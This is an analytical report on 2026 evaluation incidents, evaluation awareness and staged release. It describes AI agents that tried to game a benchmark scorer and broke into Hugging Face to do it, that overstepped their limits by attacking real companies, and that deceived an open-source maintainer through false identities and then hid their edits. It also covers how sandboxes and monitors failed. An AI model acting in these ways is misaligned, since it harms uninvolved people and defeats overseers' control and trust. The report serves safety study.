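The attack began with an attempt to cheat. To pass an ExploitGym task, an agent is supposed to obtain a flag by exploiting a particular flaw in a program. Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to calculate the flags without using the flaws. But they had read the benchmark's paper online and believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained each flag. Many hoped to find out on Hugging Face how that check worked so they could fool it. OpenAI's scorer had no such check, so the agents could have submitted the calculated flags at once, and the break-in did not improve their scores.

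In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described the goal as stealing test solutions. Wijk and colleagues used an AI model to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. The model classified 97 as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 as seeking solutions or records of earlier attempts. The scorer was more often the main goal.

Hard tasks seem to have caused much of this. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. This may be partly because agents spent longer on unsolved tasks and so had more time to find the board.

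Some tasks that counted as solved may also have been impossible to solve as intended. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by the benchmark's creators that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs cannot be exploited with the intended flaw. If that applies to all 898 tasks, at least 269 cannot be solved that way, so models must have obtained the flags for about 70 of them by other means. The scores would then overstate what the models could do by the intended method.

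The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote in its reasoning, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few declined to take part, and one vetoed another's proposal to email the owner of a dataset because it considered this social engineering (manipulating a person to get access). But Wijk and colleagues found no agent that tried to alert a human, and only three to six that considered it.

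Their investigation had limits. OpenAI set its scope and could remove non-public information, though the investigators write that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they mark it. Nearly all their data came from 7 July or later, so they had only OpenAI's account of the warnings in May and June and the decision to resume. They also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse transcripts that were often millions of words or word fragments long. The model made errors, and they could not rule out that it had misled them, because it was one of the models involved in the attack.

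### The open connection at Irregular

Anthropic began reviewing its own evaluations on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. By the next day it had found three incidents, the earliest from April. In each, Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular had left the environment connected, so Claude could get online without bypassing any safeguards.

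Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack the made-up company that shared its name with a real one. In four runs it had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company online, broke in and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four, it eventually recognised that the system was real but did not stop. In two, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

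Claude Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped software package in a public registry, expecting a fictional company to install it. It had noted that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that Claude had not known existed, and Claude used credentials from that system to get further into the company's systems.

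An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. Later in the run it found that the machine was unrelated to the exercise, inferred that the machine was real, and stopped.

Only the newest of the three models stopped, but Anthropic cautions against drawing conclusions from this. Each model had a different task and different clues, and two of the incidents were each a single run.

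Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company blamed both. It wrote that the models may have interpreted evidence in a way that let them keep believing they were in a simulation, and that they had been willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. The later account fits the evidence better. The false statement about internet access helps explain why Opus 4.7 started, but it does not excuse the model for continuing after it had recognised a real company.

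By September, Anthropic had counted four incidents, all in evaluations built by the same partner. A wider scan of 481 million transcripts found no others of similar or worse severity (The Next Web, *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*).

Other developers had the same problem. According to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI all compromised outside organisations during Irregular's tests. Meta confirmed its case to Fortune (2026), and US senator Blunt Rochester (2026) identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 in a letter to the company. Irregular acknowledges in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that it unintentionally made internet access available. It told Semafor that this was not a "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action". That is a fair description, but it means that an ordinary mistake at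 one supplier was enough to expose outside organisations to three developers' models.

### The internet access UK AISI allowed

On 25 July, four days after OpenAI's disclosure, agents in a UK AISI evaluation began acting against real people and organisations. UK AISI was testing seven models on two cyber ranges, in 122 runs. It found 19 actions outside the scope of the test, in 10 of the runs.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 out-of-bounds actions, across 9 of its 43 runs (21 per cent). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (3 per cent). The other five models took none in a combined 44 runs. But most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, and some later agents reused what earlier ones had left behind, so the runs were not independent trials.

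In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and UK AISI found no evidence that the attempt caused harm. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the institute called this its clearest example of an agent acting against a real person in a sustained, potentially deceptive way without being specifically asked to.

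The design of the test was part of the cause. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the intended scope. UK AISI had also not told the agents to avoid social engineering, because it had not thought that models with alignment training clearly needed the instruction. But some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. UK AISI is still uncertain when the agents understood that their actions were real.

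### Why the rates cannot be compared

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier | Defeated by agents | Missing by mistake | Open by design |
| Number reported | About 700 of tens of thousands of agents | 6 of 141,006 runs | 10 of 122 runs |
| What the number counts | Agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face | Runs that gained unauthorised access to a real organisation | Runs with any action outside the test's scope |
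| Delay before discovery | 12 days from renewed internet access to the link with Hugging Face | Up to about three months | Three days |

Ten runs in 122 is 8.2 per cent and six in 141,006 is 0.004 per cent, so the first rate is about 1,900 times the second. This does not mean that the agents at UK AISI were 1,900 times as dangerous, especially since Mythos 5 was involved in both cases.

Anthropic counted only runs in which Claude got into a real organisation's systems, while UK AISI also counted attempts that failed, including its most serious ones. By Anthropic's standard, UK AISI's count would probably be much lower. The totals also cover different kinds of runs. All 122 of UK AISI's runs had open internet access, but Anthropic's 141,006 were runs in which Claude could have obtained it, and Anthropic's July report does not give the number that took place in the wrongly connected environments.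 If only a few thousand did, the rate among those would be far higher than 0.004 per cent.

OpenAI's figure is even harder to interpret as a rate, because its agents influenced one another. About 20 per cent of the agents on the message board were taking part in the attack before one of them confirmed a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers. The share then rose above 90 per cent. The 700 therefore can't be treated as independent decisions to attack. A slightly different start might have produced no attackers or several thousand.

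### What a sled could not do

At Edwards, each brake repair only exposed the next weakest part. After the repairs at OpenAI, the agents' behavior was more like a search. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt store failed on 6 July, but agents found another way within two days. Agents with more time to reason were also more likely to find the message board. Engineers could test a brake against the greatest load they expected, but testers have no similar figure for a sandbox because they do not know which flaws an agent will find or how long it will look.

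The agents also passed on what they found. In the sled tests, one run could wear out a brake for the next, but only the crew could learn from it. OpenAI erased the agents' old messages when it rebuilt the package store, but its internal research model had been in training while the earlier message board and internet route existed. Some agents had earned rewards in training for getting around restrictions, so the model may have kept that habit after the messages were gone. On 19 July, agents running a different model regained administrator access with keys that earlier agents had left in the new store. At UK AISI, an agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate, and later agents reused its accounts.

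The people at risk from a sled were on it or near the track. Those affected by the agents included Hugging Face; a customer of the cloud company Modal, whose software the agents used as a base; and a volunteer or employee reviewing code for an open-source project. None of them had agreed to take part in a test. A list of Mythos 5's intended targets would not have included the security company it compromised.

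A sled crew also knew almost at once when a run had gone wrong, because the sled had broken apart or ended up in the desert. Anthropic's earliest incident went unnoticed from April until late July. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the time of its first report had not noticed anything either. At OpenAI, staff saw parts of the problem in May, June and early July, but nobody connected them.

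### Whether to stop after a warning

The Daisy Track crew suspended its B-52 harness tests after one run put a volunteer in hospital for two days. OpenAI let its evaluation continue after the alert on 27 June, and resumed testing two days after discovering that agents had taken over the package store.

This comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI. Stapp kept riding despite cracked ribs and concussions, and his group continued its windblast tests after chimpanzees died. OpenAI paused and made repairs, and like the Daisy crew it treated the event as an equipment fault. But the harness had probably caused the volunteer's injury, while the flaw in the package store only gave the agents a way out. OpenAI closed it and then launched thousands more persistent agents, many with tasks they could not solve.

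A network scan during a hacking test is also ambiguous, which makes it easier to overlook than a volunteer in hospital. This is a reason to decide in advance which results will stop a series, as the Naval Biodynamics Laboratory did when it listed the injuries it would accept. Responders had confirmed that the activity behind the 27 June alert was real, so OpenAI's new 30-minute rule would have stopped the run if the alert had counted as severe.

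OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The monitor reads the agents' chain of thought, the reasoning they write out as they work. OpenAI improved the monitor using lessons from this incident, so it may work less well on incidents that look different.

### The reply that safeguards were off

OpenAI and Anthropic both point out that the models ran without the safeguards of their public products, which would have flagged or blocked much of what happened. Most runs also stayed within bounds. UK AISI found nothing out of scope in 112 of its 122 runs. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, at most 6 per cent used the main message board.

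This is a good reason not to assume that public versions of these models are breaking into companies during ordinary use. It is less reassuring about the tests themselves, because testers will keep switching safeguards off over many thousands of runs to measure what models can do.

The agents that behaved well may also have been in easier situations. Of the 533 agents active on OpenAI's message board at the height of the attack, over 90 per cent quickly joined in. Those that never found the board may have had solvable tasks or less time, and it is unclear how many would have refused.

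OpenAI describes the incident as an outlier that required a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. Faulty tasks are not rare on their own. In a spring review of the environments it was using for reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards successful attempts, Anthropic flagged more than 10 per cent for problems that included broken tasks and opportunities to cheat. UK AISI's prompts had a similar fault.

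### The remedies and what they cost

Each kind of failure needs a different remedy. OpenAI has strengthened its sandboxes and networks, and UK AISI has tightened its internet controls. To catch a barrier that was left out by mistake, someone has to check for it before the test.

Anthropic now asks outside organisations to make this check before every evaluation of its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards. By default, the sandbox should connect only to the model. Testers should also first have the model try to escape under close supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. This is much like sending a dummy down the track to test the brakes, except that the model being tested also helps find the faults.

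Anthropic also has a rule to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims, such as "You do not have internet access". If the connection is open by mistake, the instruction still applies, but the claim is false and gives the model a reason to think that real systems are simulated. During the test, a monitor should end any run that goes out of scope and alert a person.

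These changes have slowed research. Anthropic paused its external cyber evaluations and, more briefly, its internal ones. It also paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that OpenAI stopped some of its training after the incident. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August, and the company described the cost and delays to its research as significant.

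The tests may also become less realistic, because a criminal would not tell an AI model to stay within a list of approved targets. A monitor that wrongly ends a run can make a model look less capable than it is, just as a missing software package can. Anthropic has called for a broader discussion of how to weigh the realism of internet access against its risks. It allows exceptions to its own default, but says it will first work with testers to find out whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that exceeds its scope.

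The rule that every task should be solvable in principle could make a test miss new abilities. The easiest way to show that a task is solvable is usually to solve it. If OpenAI dropped the 198 ExploitGym tasks that none of its models had solved, its agents would have less reason to cheat. But some of those tasks may be solvable but very difficult, and a model that solved one would show an ability that no earlier model had.

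## Whether behaviour in a test predicts behaviour in use

Suppose the bookshop agent completes 1,000 test runs without going beyond its job. This result may not predict its behaviour in real shops if it recognised the test, if the public version has different instructions and tools, or if it misbehaves too rarely for 1,000 runs to reveal it. Sled researchers faced versions of the last two problems, because pilots wore different harnesses from the volunteers and few volunteers rode the sleds. They did not face the first, because being in a test did not make a volunteer's spine any stronger.

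### Models that suspect a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's belief, right or wrong, that it is being tested. Researchers usually look for it in the chain of thought. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AISI, 2026) reports that when UK AISI tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. An alignment evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend, while a capability evaluation tests what it can do.

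Considering a possibility is weaker than believing it. The suspicion would also matter less if the model were just as suspicious in real use, because it would then influence behaviour in both settings. But this suspicion is much more common than it was in Mythos 5, the model behind most of the out-of-bounds actions at UK AISI in July. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluation in which Mythos 5 raised the possibility in only 2 per cent of runs.

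Anthropic tested Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of scenarios and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 per cent, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic cautions that Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of a test more often than other recent Claude models, which makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

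A simple calculation shows how much this suspicion could hide. Let s be the share of runs in which a model suspects a test, a its rate of misbehaviour in those runs, and b its rate in the others. The test measures the average of the two:

measured rate = s × a + (1 − s) × b

UK AISI's 96 per cent comes from a different test, but suppose it also held in Anthropic's sandbox. If Mythos 5.2 behaved perfectly whenever it was suspicious, b would be 0.031 ÷ 0.04, or 78 per cent. This is the maximum, and the true rate may be far lower. For Mythos 5, with s at 2 per cent, b must lie between 38 and 40 per cent. Although the older model's result was much worse, it gave much better evidence of how the model acts when it suspects nothing.

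Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had this problem with an earlier Claude model, Opus 4.6. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, early versions showed so much evaluation awareness that Apollo doubted it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

### Models that think their targets are fake

A model may suspect that its surroundings are simulated, which can distort a test's result in either direction. It may attack a company it thinks is invented when it would have left a real one alone, so the test overstates the danger. The test can also understate the danger, because a model may hold back if it thinks someone is grading its conduct.

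Järviniemi and colleagues at UK AISI encountered both effects after the July incident. They built 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges in which the agent started with a summary of its earlier failed attempts. Another AI model generated fake responses to the agent's commands, so nothing the agent did could reach a real system. The researchers counted how often the agent tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge.

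| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason the model gave when it held back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
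| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89 per cent of its runs that the responses to its commands were fabricated, so its 32 per cent attack rate may be weak evidence of what it would do to a real person. The attacks still broke the rules of the simulated challenge. The Claude models released after Mythos 5 attacked far less often but suspected an alignment test far more often, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not say how much of the improvement came from better alignment.

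The two models with zeros in the table also held back for different reasons. Opus 5.5 mostly did so because it considered the attack wrong or outside its task, while GPT-5.5 mostly did so because it ran into obstacles or expected to. A more capable model with GPT-5.5's inclinations might get past those obstacles, and the attack rate was higher in the two later OpenAI models.

It is risky to dismiss bad behaviour because a model believed its target was simulated. In July, Mythos 5 believed that a real software maintainer was simulated, and its reasons were poor. One was that the maintainer's project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, which many human programmers also keep. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure, whatever the model says about a simulation.

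Asking a model about its intentions doesn't reliably predict its behaviour either, and can make it look safer than it is. The same researchers replayed the July attack in a simulation and edited the agent's summary of its earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Once about four had been added, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. Yet when it resumed the task, it kept attacking in every sample, even with all 16. After the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 samples. Most of the other models also attacked in situations where they had said it would harm real people, though less consistently.

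### Experiments that change what a model believes

A model that behaves well when it suspects it is being tested may behave just as well without that suspicion. To find out whether the suspicion affects its behaviour, researchers have to change the suspicion and keep everything else the same.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models behaved in OpenAI's safety evaluations and in comparable situations in real use. Each situation was a long task in which an agent met a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and had to decide how to respond. All six models did worse in the evaluations than in real use, so the evaluations were too pessimistic. The gap was largest for the models that most often misjudged what the evaluation was for.

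Hsu and Arnesen then told agents that they were in an evaluation, which made no significant difference. But describing what the evaluation measured shifted the success rate substantially, in one direction when the description was correct and in the other when it was false. The agents may have adjusted their behaviour to what they thought was being tested. Suppose the bookshop agent finds a note telling it to leave the payment settings alone. It may look for a way around the note if it thinks the test measures persistence, but it will probably stop and ask if it thinks the test measures caution.

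A smaller experiment seems at first to contradict this. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), a researcher who writes as peralice gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it to cheat, and it cheated in 34 per cent of runs. The rate fell to 7 per cent when the prompt began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line reduced cheating by the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57 to 53 per cent.

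But that line also told the model what the test was about, so it was closer to Hsu and Arnesen's second experiment than to their first. The result comes from one task and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task that had exploitable flaws but that nobody had designed as a trap. If that pattern holds, tests with obvious temptations will make the model look more honest than it is.

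*Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) draws a similar distinction for harmful requests. A model may think the user is testing its capabilities, including its ability to get around restrictions, or it may think the user is testing what it will refuse. The researchers tried eleven openings for the model's reasoning that stated one belief or the other, plus a neutral "The user is testing me." According to the paper's subtitle, the belief that the test is about capabilities is the one that predicts compliance. An average over all runs in which the model suspects a test could hide this, because the two beliefs may push behaviour in opposite directions.

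Small differences in wording can also change a model's behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used a model trained to produce a distinctive marker in response to tests. The marker became more common when the model was told it was being evaluated and nearly disappeared when it was told it was not. Telling the model it was in deployment had a much weaker effect, perhaps because a developer can also evaluate a model already in use.

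Researchers can also alter the model's internal activity directly, which is called steering. They find a pattern of activity that differs between tests and ordinary use, then add or subtract it while the model works. Steering can affect awareness of being tested that never appears in the chain of thought, but the results are harder to interpret. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) points out that the pattern may overlap with the one that makes a model refuse requests. If a steered model refuses less, the steering may have removed its awareness of the test or weakened its refusals directly.

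Anthropic also looks for unspoken awareness. For Mythos 5.2, an investigator used tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge scored each transcript of an automated alignment audit. In 43 per cent of the transcripts, the readings linked awareness of a test to something the model chose to do, up from 36 per cent for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema reports these figures and objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how the behaviour changed, or even in which direction. Without that estimate, nobody can separate a from b in the calculation above.

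### Different instructions and tools

The version that developers test may also behave differently from the one they release. OpenAI found that a public product's instructions and software cut break-ins outside the task more than 100-fold. The drop was about the same for ChatGPT and for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, whose instructions encourage it to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions.

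This supports OpenAI's argument that the July behaviour does not represent its products. So does the fact that the tests gave some agents far more time to reason than any public product allows.

The 100-fold drop in dangerous behaviour is also a reason for concern, because losing the page or so of instructions that produced it can reverse it. Businesses that build their own agents commonly write their own instructions. According to Anthropic, some of its partners have access to Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards, so a test without safeguards may be more realistic for them. A developer's own researchers may also use models in ways that the public cannot.

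A 100-fold reduction in misbehaviour can also leave many incidents when a model is widely used. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5 per cent of runs without the public instructions and in 0.05 per cent with them. With the instructions, it would still misbehave about 50 times in 100,000 similar tasks, but a tester who ran it 1,000 times would have about a 61 per cent chance of seeing no misbehaviour.

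Developers therefore also need to test the version with safeguards to estimate how often ordinary users will encounter a problem. OpenAI's experiments covered only one kind of task, so developers should not apply the factor of 100 to bad test results in general.

### Failures too rare for the test

Even a perfectly realistic test can miss a rare failure. If an agent goes wrong once in 100,000 runs, 1,000 test runs have about a 1 per cent chance of including a failure, but a million runs in real use will include about ten failures. A thousand test runs without a failure rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only failure rates above about 0.3 per cent, and a rate just below that would mean nearly 3,000 failures in a million runs.

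Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from a small test by measuring each query's elicitation probability, the chance that any one answer to it shows the behaviour being tested for. A model chooses its words partly at random, so the same query may produce a refusal 999 times and a harmful answer once. An ordinary test that sends the query once will probably record a refusal. Jones and colleagues can estimate the elicitation probability by sending the query many times. They can also calculate, with less computation, how likely the model is to produce one particular harmful sentence.

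Most of the danger comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities. The worst of 1,000 test queries roughly indicates what the top 0.1 per cent are like, but a developer who expects 100,000 queries in real use needs to know about the top 0.001 per cent. The method estimates this by extending the trend among the worst test queries.

First, the researchers convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. They then look at the share of queries that score above each level. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with floods and other rare extremes, predicts that under certain conditions the logarithm of this share falls along a straight line at the high end:

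log(share above the score) = a × score + b

The researchers find a and b by fitting the line to the ten highest scores in the test. The worst of n queries should be at about the level that a share of 1/n exceeds. Setting the share to 1/n and rearranging gives:

score = −(log n + b) ÷ a

Finally, they convert the score back into a probability, p = exp(−exp(−score)).

The line implies that each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −log p by the same factor. Suppose the worst query in 100 has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, and the worst in 1,000 has a 1 in 1,000 chance. These chances are 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³, so the exponent has shrunk by a quarter, and it should shrink by a quarter again with each further tenfold increase.

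| Number of queries | Exponent | Chance of a harmful answer from the worst query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 | −3 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 | −2.25 | 1 in 178 |
| 100,000 | −1.69 | 1 in 49 |

In this example, the test might well produce no harmful answers, yet the forecast is that real use will include a query that gets a harmful answer about one time in 49. Jones and colleagues can also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer when users send each query once, by drawing many probabilities from the same curve.

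The researchers tried the method on two Claude models from 2024 and the corresponding base models, which had not yet been trained to behave as assistants. An AI model wrote requests for instructions for making 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of these requests to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 others. Their forecast was too low, and so falsely reassuring, 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

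The errors could still be large. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time, but the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28 per cent must have missed by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. One reason is that the line depends on only ten queries, so one unusual query can tilt it. Another is that the worst query in a large group depends partly on luck, which no method can predict.

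The method also assumes that the test queries come from the same distribution as those in real use. A model that recognises tests may break this assumption even if the wording is identical, because its output probabilities change when it classifies a query as a test. Jones and colleagues considered only attackers who do not adapt, so an attacker who studies the model's refusals and adjusts the next query may also break the assumption.

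Probabilities are even harder to estimate for agents. An agent's run may take thousands of steps, and no single sentence corresponds to "broke into a company", so testers would have to repeat whole runs many times to estimate each one. Agents may also influence one another, as OpenAI's did in July, and multiplying their separate probabilities then gives the wrong answer.

### Tests built from real use

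A developer can make a test more realistic by taking real conversations with an older model, removing the last reply from each and having the new model write it. The queries are then as untidy as those in ordinary use, and the model has fewer clues that it is being tested. Such a collection also comes closer to meeting the main assumption behind the forecasts, though Jones and colleagues note that data from an early trial cannot show how use will change over time. People may also ask a more capable model for things that nobody asked of the old one.

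Replaying an agent's work is harder. If the new bookshop agent opens a file that the old one never opened, the record contains no response, and someone has to simulate one. A model may notice that the response is simulated, as GPT-6 Astra usually did at UK AISI. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists deployment simulation alongside fixed tests, monitoring in real use and audits that try to provoke bad behaviour. OpenAI has begun to track the gap that Hsu and Arnesen found, so it can correct for a test that is consistently too harsh or too lenient.

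Testers can also check whether a simulation can reveal the behaviour they are looking for. Anthropic trained a model on 80 real training environments that earlier models had cheated in or could have cheated in. In simulations based partly on the July incidents, this model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems, while the public Claude models Anthropic tested did not misbehave to the same degree. The simulations could therefore expose a model with this flaw, but they might miss one that was better at recognising tests.

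### A real shop and a simulated one

A small live trial avoids the problem of simulation. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers by message, while people from Andon Labs did the physical work. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the shop lost money. The model sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, invented a payment account and let employees talk it into discounts.

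*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) describes a simulated version that Andon Labs had already built. The agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine, and a formula determines how much customers buy at each price. Sonnet 3.7 roughly tripled its money on average. The simulation predicted profit poorly, partly because Anthropic's employees haggled and claimed to deserve discounts, which the formula did not simulate.

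The simulation was a better guide to another weakness, the tendency of agents to lose track of what was happening. In some simulated runs they never recovered, and one Claude model tried to report its daily fee to the FBI as a crime. In the real shop, Sonnet 3.7 spent part of two days insisting that it was a person and promised to deliver orders in a blazer and tie.

In a second phase, which Anthropic reported in December 2025, newer Claude models ran the business with better tools for tracking customers and costs. Weekly losses became rare, but because both the models and the tools had changed, the trial could not show how much each contributed. Employees could still lead the agents into bad deals, including a contract for future delivery of onions that would have broken US law.

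Project Vend was a hazard-limited test, one in which the worst plausible failure does only bounded, acceptable harm. The shop had little money to lose, and its customers knew that an AI model was running it. They were also unusually keen to trick the model, so the shop might have lost less money with ordinary shoppers. One shop also makes too few sales to reveal a failure that happens once in 100,000.

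## Releasing an AI system in steps

A thousand shops would do enough business to reveal a failure that happens once in 100,000 sales, but they would also put a thousand owners' money at risk. A staged release is a compromise between learning more about the system and exposing fewer owners to losses.

Developers follow no standard sequence, but most releases of frontier models go through some version of these steps.

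| Step | Who uses the model | What the developer has to decide first |
|---|---|---|
| Research use | A small team, mostly in sandboxes | Whether the tests are contained |
| Company-wide internal use | Staff, on the company's own systems | Whether the model might damage those systems |
| Chosen partners | Outside organisations that the developer has vetted | Whether to trust them with the model's full abilities |
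| Limited public access | Some of the public, or everyone with some abilities blocked | Whether the safeguards hold against strangers |
| General release | Anyone | Whether the remaining harm is acceptable at full scale |

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that seven developers disclosed their release stages. Google, for example, may release a model first to its own staff, then to trusted testers outside the company, and then to a small share of its users.

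### GPT-2 in four sizes

In 2019, OpenAI released GPT-2, a model that could continue a text for several fairly coherent paragraphs. The company feared that people would use it to produce deceptive or abusive writing in bulk, so it published four versions of increasing size over nine months. The first came out in February and had 124 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Versions with 355 million, 774 million and about 1.5 billion parameters followed in May, August and November.

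OpenAI's report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that the gaps between releases allowed time to study risks and benefits as the models grew. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing out of 10. The three larger versions scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91. The last increase was small, which made OpenAI more inclined to publish the largest model.

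Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could train GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95 per cent of the largest model's text, although OpenAI had written in August that a detector in real use would probably need at least 99.9 per cent accuracy. OpenAI had also said that a partner's findings might change its release plan, but not which findings would. It released the largest model in November, noting that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

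Waiting longer might have achieved little, because by August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, recounts that the independent researcher Conor Leahy intended to publish his copy in defiance of OpenAI but changed his mind after talking to the company and others. Many machine learning researchers thought OpenAI was seeking publicity, and complained that withholding the model made its work harder to check.

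OpenAI's policy director, Jack Clark, told MIT Technology Review that the field would need many historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one. In *Claude Mythos*, the commentator thezvi considers the worry about GPT-2 reasonable at the time but the model harmless in hindsight, so its release could not show whether nine months of caution had prevented anything.

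### Claude Mythos Preview

OpenAI released GPT-2 to the whole public in successively larger versions. In 2026, Anthropic instead widened the audience for Claude Mythos Preview.

Mythos Preview's first release outside the research team was to Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic had previously let staff use a new model as soon as tests during training looked good. Mythos Preview seemed so capable that the company added a 24-hour review, during which only a small group could use it. A team ran about a dozen kinds of test, including a replay of a week of real coding requests from staff. The team found no sign of coherent hidden goals, and Anthropic opened the model to staff on 24 February.

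Staff then saw a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions. In several, the model searched a computer's memory for passwords that Anthropic had deliberately kept from it. In another, when a researcher asked it to stop one evaluation, it shut down similar evaluations belonging to everyone else. In its system card, the report it publishes on a model's tests, Anthropic acknowledges that the review caught none of the most concerning behaviour. The automated tests could not imitate very long working sessions, and the small group of testers used the model in fewer ways than the whole company did. Anthropic changed the training in response and reports that the final version was much better.

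On 7 April, Anthropic gave the model to about 50 outside organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. It could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the partners were to use it to repair important software before attackers had anything similar. By early June, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). They also learned that checking, reporting and repairing flaws now took longer than finding them, which no sandbox test of the model would have revealed.

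*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) supports giving defenders a head start. It models the release of a new AI model as a game between a defender and an attacker, and compares giving the model to both at once with giving it to the defender first. For Mythos Preview, giving it to the defender first was better in 95 per cent of simulations with varied assumptions. The median head start was 12 rounds of the game, which do not translate directly into weeks.

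Anthropic added about 150 organisations on 2 June. In the same announcement, it wrote that a general release would need highly robust safeguards, which neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other company had yet developed. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and described the model's new safeguards as robust enough. Fable 5 used the same underlying model as Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, but added classifiers that passed risky requests to a weaker model. Testers had been attacking these safeguards for weeks, so Anthropic was probably closer to a release than it had suggested on 2 June. Still, nobody outside the company could have predicted the release from the condition it had published.

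There was strong evidence on misuse to support the release. Anthropic reports that outside bug hunters worked for more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards on a wide range of requests, though UK AISI made progress towards one in a short test.

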